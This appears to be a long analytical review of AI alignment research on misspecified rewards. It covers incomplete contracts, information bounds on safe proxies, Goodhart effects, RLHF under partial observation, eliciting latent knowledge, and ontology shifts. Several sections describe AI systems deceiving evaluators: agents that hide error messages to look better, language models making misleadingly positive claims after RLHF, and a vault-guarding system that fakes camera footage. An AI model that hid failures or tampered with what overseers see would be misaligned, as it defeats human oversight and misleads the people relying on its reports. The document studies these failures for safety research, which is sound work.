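A proxy reward that nobody revises easily meets the troublesome assumption that there is no renegotiation. But a fixed proxy lacks the step on which the theorem depends. In the simple contract, the buyer looks at the good next year and decides whether it is the right one. A program that computes f(o(w)) has only the description to go on, and nobody can add afterwards that this particular tidy room was worth −5.

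A designer could add that step by asking the householder to rate each finished room, so nobody would have to list vases in advance. The theorem supports having someone judge the results, but it doesn't support using a fixed proxy.

Even with a judge, the other assumptions are demanding. Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the state afterwards, so the householder would have to notice the vase. They also assume that the parties can forecast their payoffs. A recommender's designer who has never thought about community well-being would leave it out when forecasting U, and so would fail to forecast the harm as well as to describe it. Maskin admits that he relied "exceedingly heavily" on this kind of foresight, and accepts that real people may not have it.

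The theorem also fails when a contract needs to depend on evidence that has no value in itself. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a widget comes out blue if its maker worked hard and red if not. The buyer cares about the widget's quality, which depends partly on luck, but not about its colour. A contract that mentions colour can tie the maker's pay directly to hard work. If nobody foresaw the colours, the contract can tie pay only to quality, so the maker bears the risk of bad luck.

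Rewards for mathematics have a similar difficulty. Someone who has the right answer may no longer need the working, but the working is good evidence of whether the system will be right next time. A reward based only on the answer's value gives no credit for sound working, so the designer has to think of rewarding it in advance.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point to another way of filling gaps. A person hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law, custom and conscience supply "implied terms". They want AI systems to draw on the same sources. They don't propose writing all of a community's norms into the system, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, but it may not be if the vase is sacred to those patients.

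A modern language model knows much more about such norms than a box-moving robot does. But the human mover also has a reason to act on them, such as the risk of being fired or feeling ashamed. A reward that counts only boxes gives the robot no such reason, however much it knows.

### From omissions to harm

Some unlisted contingencies matter, as with the key-value store that would have lost its customers' data. Still, people rely on incomplete contracts every day, and most deals turn out fine. This is partly because of implied terms, and partly because the unlisted contingency is often an accident, like the hurricane, and nobody is looking for it.

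An unlisted contingency that would otherwise be rare can become common if it raises an optimiser's score. A clumsy mover may break a vase once in a hundred trips, while a robot that saves time by going through the vase breaks it on every trip. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that a capable system will reach outcomes the list should have ruled out.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

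Marklund and colleagues prove a version of that premise in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the source of the energy-grid example. They ask how much a proxy must convey about the true reward before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their answer uses these terms:

- An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything that happens on the grid while the agent runs it. The true reward r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1.
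- The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, r̂.
- The information in the proxy is the mutual information I(r*; r̂), in bits. If the designer builds the proxy from a message of fixed length, such as a program or a set of recorded human choices, the message must have at least this many bits.
- The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected reward from a policy picked with no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless.
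- The primordial value V̄ is the best expected true reward from expertly maximising a reward function that has nothing to do with the true one. Its standard deviation is σ̄. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where both are close to zero, because a superintelligent robot would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary pattern.
- The primordial baseline, b, is V̄ + σ̄/2.
- The safety threshold V† lies between b and V₀. Expected reward below it counts as catastrophic.
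- The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about by trying, averaged over the environments it might face. The letter p stands for the highest attainability of any outcome.

The theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))].

The expression in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the distributions describe flips of two coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one with probability b. If V† is 0.5 and b is 0.01, the divergence is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.33 bits.

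| Safety threshold | Primordial baseline | Highest attainability | Minimum information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.3 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.5 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 9.0 million bits |

Marklund and colleagues work through a special case that shows why attainability has such a large effect. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each outcome also has one of a million labels, assigned at random. Only the outcomes with one particular label are attainable, and the designer doesn't know which label when writing the proxy.

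The agent learns the label and picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward among those with that label. For the agent to be safe half the time, its pick must be safe for about half of the million labels, whereas a random pick would be safe for one in a hundred. This requires at least 2.33 bits per label on average. The rewards under different labels are independent, so information about one label doesn't help with another, and the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits in total. If every outcome were attainable, there would be only one label, and the proxy would need to identify only one good outcome.

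### How large the number really is

A requirement of 2.3 million bits would not stop anyone, since that is about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be astronomically larger. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes because any given one is very unlikely to be attainable.

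I doubt the terabytes are a good estimate of the bracket, which reflects how hard it is to find some safe outcome. Finding one can take far fewer bits than describing one in full.

With V† at 0.5, the bracket reaches a terabyte only if b is about 2^(−16 trillion). That is conceivable if nearly every outcome in the model is noise that nobody would want, but the paper doesn't show that b is this small.

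The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is. It also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable, that the reward depends only on outcomes, and that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the environment. In the special case, a designer who could wait until the agent had found the label would need only 2.3 bits.

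### Outcomes that come in groups

The independence assumption is false, since people who dislike one blackout dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and the true reward is the same within each group but independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the highest chance an agent could have of bringing about some outcome in a given group.

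This can greatly reduce the number of bits required. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable is then about 63%, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps this much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to reach than any one of them. That assumption is plausible for a narrow group, such as the same blackout starting a minute earlier or later, but much less plausible for a broad one, such as "the power stays on and the safety thresholds stay where they are", which an agent could bring about in many ways.

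So a good vocabulary of broad terms could make a safe proxy easy to specify, but only if the vocabulary is complete. An ontology also sorts outcomes into groups, one for each description. In an incomplete ontology, at least one group contains outcomes that differ in U. The second version of the theorem requires the reward to be constant within each group, so it does not apply. This is an inference from the theorem's conditions, since Marklund and colleagues do not discuss incomplete ontologies. A finer grouping that separates whole vases from broken ones may well satisfy the conditions, but a designer who is unaware of vases cannot use it.

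A longer specification in the same terms has the same problem, because it can add information about how to value "tidy" and "untidy" but none about the vase.

### Why a weaker agent can do better

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits a designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some level of optimisation pressure, gives the agent an expected true reward higher than V₀.

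The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts towards those with higher proxy reward, but incurs a penalty for moving away from its starting mixture. λ sets the weight of the proxy reward relative to the penalty. At λ = 0 the agent keeps its starting mixture, and as λ grows it comes closer to maximising the proxy reward.

In their proof, Marklund and colleagues use a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. The noise favours good and bad policies equally, so the first small shift is, on average, towards better policies. The rate of improvement at λ = 0 is proportional to how much the starting policies vary in true value, so the result requires that some of them might be better than others.

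The theorem offers a designer limited reassurance, because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists. Unlike independent noise, an omitted attribute can compete with the things the proxy counts. Policies that score higher on the proxy then tend to have less of that attribute, and even the first small shift toward them can be harmful. In the recommender example the first steps helped, but the vase robot does harm as soon as it prefers the quick route.

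### *Take Goodhart Seriously*

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also concludes that optimisation needs a limit, but its argument starts from the training process. It argues that even a perfect specification would not produce a system that satisfies it, because a network of limited size can't represent every function, finite training data differs from the world, and training stops before it finds the best solution. Each of these adds an error that a longer specification would not remove.

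They combine this with recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which studies the error ξ, defined as the proxy minus the goal. The effect of optimising the proxy depends mostly on how often very large errors occur compared with very large values of the goal. If very large errors are relatively rare, optimisation stays useful. As they become more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

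For example, suppose the goal value varies between candidate systems with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for 999 candidates in 1,000 and has a random error with a standard deviation of 100 for the other one. Picking from the top 1% by proxy score gives an average goal value of about 2.5. Picking from the top 0.01% gives an average of almost zero, because nearly all of those candidates scored highly through error. The average falls below zero if large positive errors also tend to go with lower goal values, as they do when a proxy ignores something that competes for resources.

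Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal, and the designer used a proxy because there was no such description.

The second claim, that the breaking point is hard to find, is better supported than the first. Not knowing how common large errors are is not evidence that they are common, and the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. The second claim has some experimental support, since true reward fell suddenly in several of Pan and colleagues' simulations as networks grew. But it also weakens the proposed remedy, because a designer who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell whether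 a given limit on optimisation is below it. Goldilocks' Law has a similar problem, because it does not specify which λ to use.

### Rewards that generalise beyond the list

A reward model learns from examples rather than from a written list of contingencies, so all of this may seem to describe an outdated way of building AI systems. The model can give a sensible score to an answer unlike any its raters saw. If it has learned that people dislike damage, it may penalise a broken vase even though no one ever mentioned vases.

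This reply is a strong objection to the first premise, because a reward can respond correctly to things that nobody listed. It also weakens the information bound, which counts information from any source, including whatever a reward model learned about human values from human writing. Human writing also contains much information about which outcomes are attainable, whereas the theorem assumes that the proxy conveys nothing about the environment beyond what the true reward does. A proxy that already reflects what is attainable doesn't have to be right about everything else.

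Maier and colleagues accept that trained networks often generalise well to new inputs with a familiar structure, but they worry about inputs with an unfamiliar one. A network trained to recognise insects from natural photographs may fail when the insect is on an unusual background, because it partly learned to recognise leaves. Many different functions fit any finite set of examples, and most of them give wrong outputs for some inputs. By Goodhart's curse, a strong optimiser tends to find those inputs.

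How well a reward model generalises also depends on its input. A model whose input covers the whole room can penalise a broken vase that nobody listed, but one that receives only data on dust, position and time cannot, however much training it gets.

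## Evaluators who cannot see or describe what matters

People who rate an AI system's work can also miss things that matter to them, either because they can't observe them or because they lack the concepts to recognize them. Someone who rates a cleaning robot from a photo of the floor may know what a broken vase is but be unable to see the vase, which a wider photo would fix. Someone who has never heard of carbon monoxide could watch the robot pile dust sheets over the boiler's flue and see nothing wrong, and no photo would give them the missing concept.

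### Hiding an error message

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the agent has access to the whole state of its environment but the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator considers which courses of events could have produced the log, gives each a probability, and averages their values, weighted by those probabilities. Given two logs, the evaluator usually prefers the one with the higher average. The standard training method treats each choice as if the evaluator had seen what actually happened. The reward it learns therefore measures how good the agent's work looks to the evaluator.

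In one example, an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also turn off error messages during the CUDA installation. Failing with the messages off subtracts 1 more point, because people dislike hidden failures.

After a hidden failure, the log shows only the drivers, as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. Stopping is worth 1 in total and a hidden failure is worth −5, so an evaluator who thinks the two are equally likely values the log at −2. An open failure is worth −4, so hiding the error makes a failed installation look better.

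The table compares two settings. In setting A, the CUDA installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In setting B, the installation works one time in ten, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (A) | Apparent value (A) | True value (B) | Apparent value (B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
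| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, and in both settings the agent learned the option with the highest apparent value. In setting A, the agent hid errors. The researchers call this deceptive inflation, which means that the agent's policy has a higher apparent value than the truly best policy and also increases the evaluator's average overestimate, here from 0 to 1.5. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to mislead.

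In setting B, the agent should stop, because the installation rarely works. But the suspicious evaluator takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent attempts the installation anyway, though it will probably fail with the errors visible. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that a policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimate but also lowers the true value. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

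They also prove that if the observations involve no randomness, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look best.

The short log is an incomplete description in the strict sense, because it covers two courses of events that differ in value by 6. By the half-difference bound, any single value assigned to it is wrong by at least 3 in one of the two cases. The evaluator in setting A keeps its larger error to exactly 3, and the agent still hides errors. If the evaluator's suspicion were above 5 in 6, it would rate the short log below an open failure, and the agent would log normally. But suspicion does harm when stopping is the right thing to do, as in setting B.

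### Evidence from trained systems

Real evaluators have made similar mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it looked like it was grasping it. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

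*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often Llama-3-8b, a small language model, made deceptively positive claims before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% where the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% where it was negative. This is what deceptive inflation would look like in a language model, but the before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from things the evaluators couldn't check. The paper concludes that the effect is stronger when the truth is unknown, which is true in percentage points but not in proportion, since the rate rose about fourfold where the truth was unknown and about sixfold where it was negative.

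An evaluator can also have the evidence available and barely look at it. Suppose the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in value and β is how strongly that difference affects the choice. An attentive rater with β = 1 who compares answers that differ by 0.1 prefers the better one 52.5% of the time, as does an inattentive rater with β = 0.01 who compares answers that differ by 10. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a nearly even split can therefore mean either that the answers are close in value or that the rater paid little attention, and the labels for that pair cannot distinguish the two. At zero attention, the labels are random, and collecting more of them provides no information about the reward.

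### When feedback still determines the target

A designer who knows what the evaluator saw and believed can try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues prove that a designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs perfectly and has unlimited comparisons can determine the true values up to a constant and an error from a set they call the ambiguity. An error belongs to this set if some reward function could produce it and it averages to zero under every belief the evaluator forms. Adding such an error to the true values would not change any of the evaluator's choices, so the comparisons cannot rule it out.

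The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned error messages off, and both versions really add 10 points. The evaluator's choices determine only the average of the two values. If the evaluator thinks the versions are equally likely, values of −90 for normal logging and 110 for hidden errors fit the choices as well as the true values do. An agent trained on those values would hide errors.

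Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four settings where the standard method had failed. The corrected method found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback left an ambiguity. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small enough mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

Real evaluators don't assign probabilities to whole courses of events, so Lang and Forré use features instead. Their evaluator cares about a list of features, each with a weight. The true value of a piece of work is the sum of each feature's weight times its true strength. The rating is the same sum, but with the strengths the evaluator believes the features have. A designer who knows these believed strengths can find the weights by solving a set of linear equations.

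In one of their examples, an evaluator rates blocks of code. Suppose, for illustration, that the true weights are −10 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

| Block | Vulnerability (believed) | Syntax errors (believed) | Simplicity (believed) | Validity (believed) | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
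| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −7 |

Block 4 contains a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. The first four ratings determine the weights of syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but they fit any weight for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. A reward learned from them could train an agent to write insecure code. In block 5 the evaluator spots a vulnerability, and the gap of 10 between the ratings of blocks 4 and 5 gives the weight for vulnerabilities. The designer can then correct the value of block 4 from 3 to −7, even though the evaluator still thinks the block is fine.

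In general, feedback determines the target in this framework if three conditions hold:

- The target is a weighted sum of features that the evaluator cares about.
- The designer knows how strong each feature really is in every possible outcome, and how strong the evaluator believed it to be in everything they rated.
- The true feature strengths of every possible outcome are a combination of the strengths that the evaluator believed in on some occasions.

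The last condition allows many mistakes, but as Lang and Forré point out, if a bad feature can ever occur, the evaluator must sometimes believe it is present. An evaluator with no concept of a vulnerability would never believe one was present, so the first column of the table would contain only zeros however many blocks they rated.

The damage depends on whether the missing concept refers to a cause of something the evaluator already cares about. The householder who has never heard of carbon monoxide still cares about everyone's health. If they sometimes notice illness and rate it badly, a designer who knows what a blocked flue does can work out that they would object to one. The problem is worse for a rater who thinks only about single posts and has no concept of community well-being. If no combination of the rater's features expresses community well-being, the first condition fails, and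 even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs would leave it out.

Asking for one overall rating does not avoid this, because raters can't take into account what they didn't see or have no concept of. Wang and Huang object to such ratings because a single score gives the agent feedback in only one dimension and leaves the rest of quality uncontrolled. That argument would also count against U, which is a single score too, even though an agent that maximised U would need no other.

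### A language model in place of the list

Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré suggest using a large language model's internal activations instead. The designer would run the model on what the evaluator saw and fit weights that predict the evaluator's ratings from the activations. The designer would then run the model on the full record of what the agent did and apply the same weights. If every human concept is a weighted sum of activations, which some interpretability research supports, the designer doesn't have to name the concepts.

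This works best if the model infers no more than the evaluator does from the same partial view. A model that recognises the vulnerability in block 4 would fit the wrong weights, because it would associate the vulnerability with a good rating. Lang and Forré therefore want a version of the model that misses what the evaluator misses, perhaps obtained by prompting it to think like a typical evaluator or by using an earlier, weaker stage of training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and haven't tested it. The last condition still applies, because ratings that never respond to a feature can't determine its weight.

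### The diamond in the vault

The AI system may represent the relevant facts even if the evaluator lacks a concept, so a designer could try asking the system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines how to train a system to answer such questions honestly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. A network called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next. People judge predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for actions that lead to videos people would approve of. It may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or makes the camera show a false picture. People approve of the resulting video because it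 looks as good as one of a safe diamond. But the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so its internal variables must reflect the tampering somehow.

Christiano and colleagues propose adding a "reporter", a second output that reads the predictor's variables and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The diamond's safety is a latent variable, which people can only infer from the video, and much of what they value may be like this. The researchers hope that training produces a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator would find the diamond's coordinates and look up which of these places they are in.

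Training might instead produce a "human simulator", a reporter that calculates what a person would believe after seeing the predicted video and the actions. If the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the human simulator answers "yes".

### Why training data may not separate the reporters

People can label only the cases they understand. In those cases, the truth is the same as what a person would believe, so the translator and the human simulator give the same answers, and training does not favor the translator. Predictable mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people make such mistakes on 100 of 10,000 videos, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 9,900.

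*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. If an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent trained on that feedback gives the answers the evaluator would accept, not the true ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, there is still a risk that the agent generalises this way. The second theorem doesn't quantify that risk, so it is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

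Harder training cases help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the video truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the watchers check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing. A reporter that simulated an ordinary watcher would get this case wrong, but one that reasoned as thoroughly as possible with human concepts would check all 100 flaws and match the operator's label.

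That reporter would fail if the AI system found an attack that no human could have thought of, such as corrupting the computer's memory through a transistor effect unknown to physicists. People might see the full list of actions and think it looked harmless. No operator could have put such an attack in the training data, so training would not penalise the reporter for missing it.

Christiano and colleagues also consider choosing between reporters by how they work. A translator needs only a dictionary, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty for complexity might favour the translator. But with a large enough predictor, the dictionary could be more complex than the model of a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator distinguishes a real diamond from a fake one even when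 the videos are identical. A bad reporter could pass that test by adding random variation to its answers. The organisation later turned to mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to distinguish cases where the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts tampering, even when the predicted video is the same.

All these counterexamples are worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any plausible system that would defeat it, however unlikely. But they think a reporter trained on easy questions might well generalise honestly, because translation may be the most natural way to answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models often represent relevant facts before they reliably report them. For example, models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found patterns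 in models' activations that track whether a statement is true.

The same paper proposes training a model under several levels of oversight and telling it which level applies, so that a developer can later ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were overseeing it. This could draw out facts that ordinary raters miss. But no evaluator in training is ideal, so the model has to extrapolate from the levels it has seen. Both "say what is true" and "say what a very careful person would accept" may fit all of those levels.

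### Can AI assistance widen what evaluators notice?

AI assistants can already help people notice more. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI-written answers more accurately with an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This suggests that an assistant should show evaluators evidence they would otherwise miss and leave the judgement to them, at least while they can still judge the evidence.

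*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested assistance on harder material. It asked 45 expert scientists to assess human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The top-rated human reviewers' points were correct 92.3% of the time, and the three AI reviewers were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate. But among correct points, the AI reviewers' were more significant. On average, 48.2% of the top-rated human's points did well on every measure, compared with 50.2% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 53.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60.0% for GPT-5.2. All three models are about a year old, so current ones may do better.

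These results are good evidence that AI can supply missing observations, since the experts could recognise a flaw once a reviewer had pointed it out. They are weaker evidence on whether AI can supply missing concepts, because an expert who could not understand a criticism would have no good way to mark it as correct or significant.

Assistants can also teach new concepts. The householder with the blocked flue needs only a short explanation of carbon monoxide. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and even assume that assistants are honest and can do science on people's behalf. But they object that training a system to explain may cost more than training it to predict. In their example, a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, would plausibly cost much more to train if it also had to explain why each protein folds as it does. If so, a developer could afford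 to train a predictor when nobody could afford to train one that also explained its concepts, and evaluators would fall behind.

People might skip the explanations and adopt the model of the world that predicts best. Christiano and colleagues worry that such a model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so someone using it could predict the video very accurately and still be unable to label whether the diamond was in the vault. They think the right correspondence might be obvious to people who studied the model for long enough, but they have no general procedure for recognising it.

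## When an agent replaces its ontology

An AI system can also lose the concepts that its goal depends on. When de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent switches to a model without atoms, it faces an ontological crisis and must reinterpret its goal before it can plan.

### The diamond maximiser

The standard thought experiment is a machine that makes as much diamond as is physically possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of writing a program for this machine, given unlimited computing power. Diamond has a short physical definition, carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, so the problem avoids the difficulty of describing human values. If it is still extremely hard, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle to giving an AI system the right goal.

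Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their system's model represents each atom as an object with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The goal, which is meant to produce diamond, is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. Then the system learns nuclear physics and switches to a model of protons, neutrons and electrons. If it keeps counting type-6 objects, it will find none, however much diamond there is.

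A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc had published one in 2011 for a small class of models.

The programmers might not know the substrate, meaning what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define carbon in terms of protons and protons in terms of quarks, but quarks may be made of something unknown. Or they might know exactly what diamond is but not know the representation, meaning how the system's model describes it. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every program that could be producing its sensory input. The program that predicts best might contain a perfect simulation of every atom in the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it.

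A complete theory of physics would establish what the world is made of but would not help anyone interpret the agent's model of it. According to Arbital, changes in the model's representation will likely cause trouble sooner, because a system will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

Rebinding can also raise questions that the original goal didn't have to answer. A system that knows about neutrons can distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two more, and must then decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who think of minds as indivisible have no reason to ask how much a creature with only some parts of a mind matters, and knowing every fact about chimpanzee brains doesn't answer the question. The system could ask its programmers what they meant,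 but its definition of "programmer" might no longer work either if it also referred to carbon atoms.

### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc gives a method for translating a goal from an old ontology, O₀, to a new one, O₁, when both are finite state models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent takes an action x, and the matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state based on the previous one. The model then produces a sensor reading, and the matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The possible actions and readings stay the same when the ontology changes.

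The goal is a utility function U, which gives each old state a number. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, so that the utility of a new state is U∘φ: translate the state into the old ontology, then apply U. The map is stochastic, so it can send one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The new state then gets the weighted average of their utilities. (Lang and Forré use a related linear map to translate between two ontologies, such as a person's and an AI model's.)

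De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. The method therefore also uses a map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and looks for the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other best. To simulate the new model, the agent translates a new state into the old ontology, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The two models should also agree about sensor readings. The best pair minimises

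Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of each matrix. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows the paper's text.)

U doesn't appear in the formula. The translation depends only on how the two models behave, so it is the same for every goal.

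### A corridor with an extra square

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc searched for the two maps with a simple hill-climbing program, which found several local optima. The table shows the best map from ten runs and the values it gives to the new squares. The last column is not from the paper and is for a different goal, standing in the third square.

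| New square | Old square it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the third square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The goal "stand at the right end" carries over unchanged, as most people would expect. Only one square in each model produces the sensor reading "right end", so a good map between the models has to match those two squares. De Blanc also considers interpreting the goal as standing one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected, but thinks this is a bit implausible.

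The match is much looser in the middle. An agent that moves left from the fourth of the five squares ends up in the third. To simulate this, φ translates the fourth square to the old third, the old model moves the agent to the old second, and φ⁻¹ translates that to the new second square with probability 0.715 and to the new third, the correct one, with probability only 0.270. No pair of maps could make the simulation perfect, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four.

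De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original. That is fair for the four old squares, which return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but the middle square of the new corridor does so only 28% of the time and is more likely to end up as either of its neighbours.

### Standing in the third square

If the goal is to stand in the third square, the translated utility is 0.496 for the new third square and 1 for the new fourth, so the agent goes to the fourth.

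In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, so whoever set the goal didn't have to choose between these descriptions. In the new corridor they describe different squares, and the map sends the old third square to the one that is one step from the right end. It keeps the old second square one step from the left end, so in effect it measures each square from the nearer end. That rule is unrelated to why anyone wanted the agent in the third square. If the reason was a charging socket two steps from the left-hand door, the agent is now in the wrong place.

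The value of 0.496 is an average over the old squares that the new one maps to, not a measure of doubt about what the goal meant. The agent has a well-defined utility function and maximises it, so it has no reason to ask anyone which square they had in mind.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) offers a way to test a translation. It treats the meaning of a goal as the behaviour that is optimal under it, so rewriting a goal preserves its meaning if the optimal behaviour stays the same. For example, a coach might give a runner points for every improvement in their time. If the runner loses nothing for getting slower, the best strategy is to repeatedly slow down and improve again. If the coach takes the points back whenever the runner slows down, the bonus no longer changes what the runner should do.

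"Stand at the right end" passes this test because the best behaviour in both corridors is to keep moving right. In the old corridor, an agent told to "stand in the third square" should take two steps right from the left end or one step left from the right end. This goal can't pass the test because no square in the new corridor can be reached in both of these ways. Any translation has to change the agent's behaviour from at least one end, and the two models don't contain the information needed to decide which.

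De Blanc's method also can't add a distinction that the old goal lacked. The tidying robot's proxy gives "tidy" a value of 2.5 and "untidy" a value of −3.5. If the robot learns a new model that includes the vase, and φ maps tidy rooms to "tidy" whether the vase is whole or broken, those rooms all still get 2.5. A translated utility is always an average of old utilities, so no state in the new model can be worth more than 2.5 or less than −3.5, although the owner's real values range from −11 to 10.

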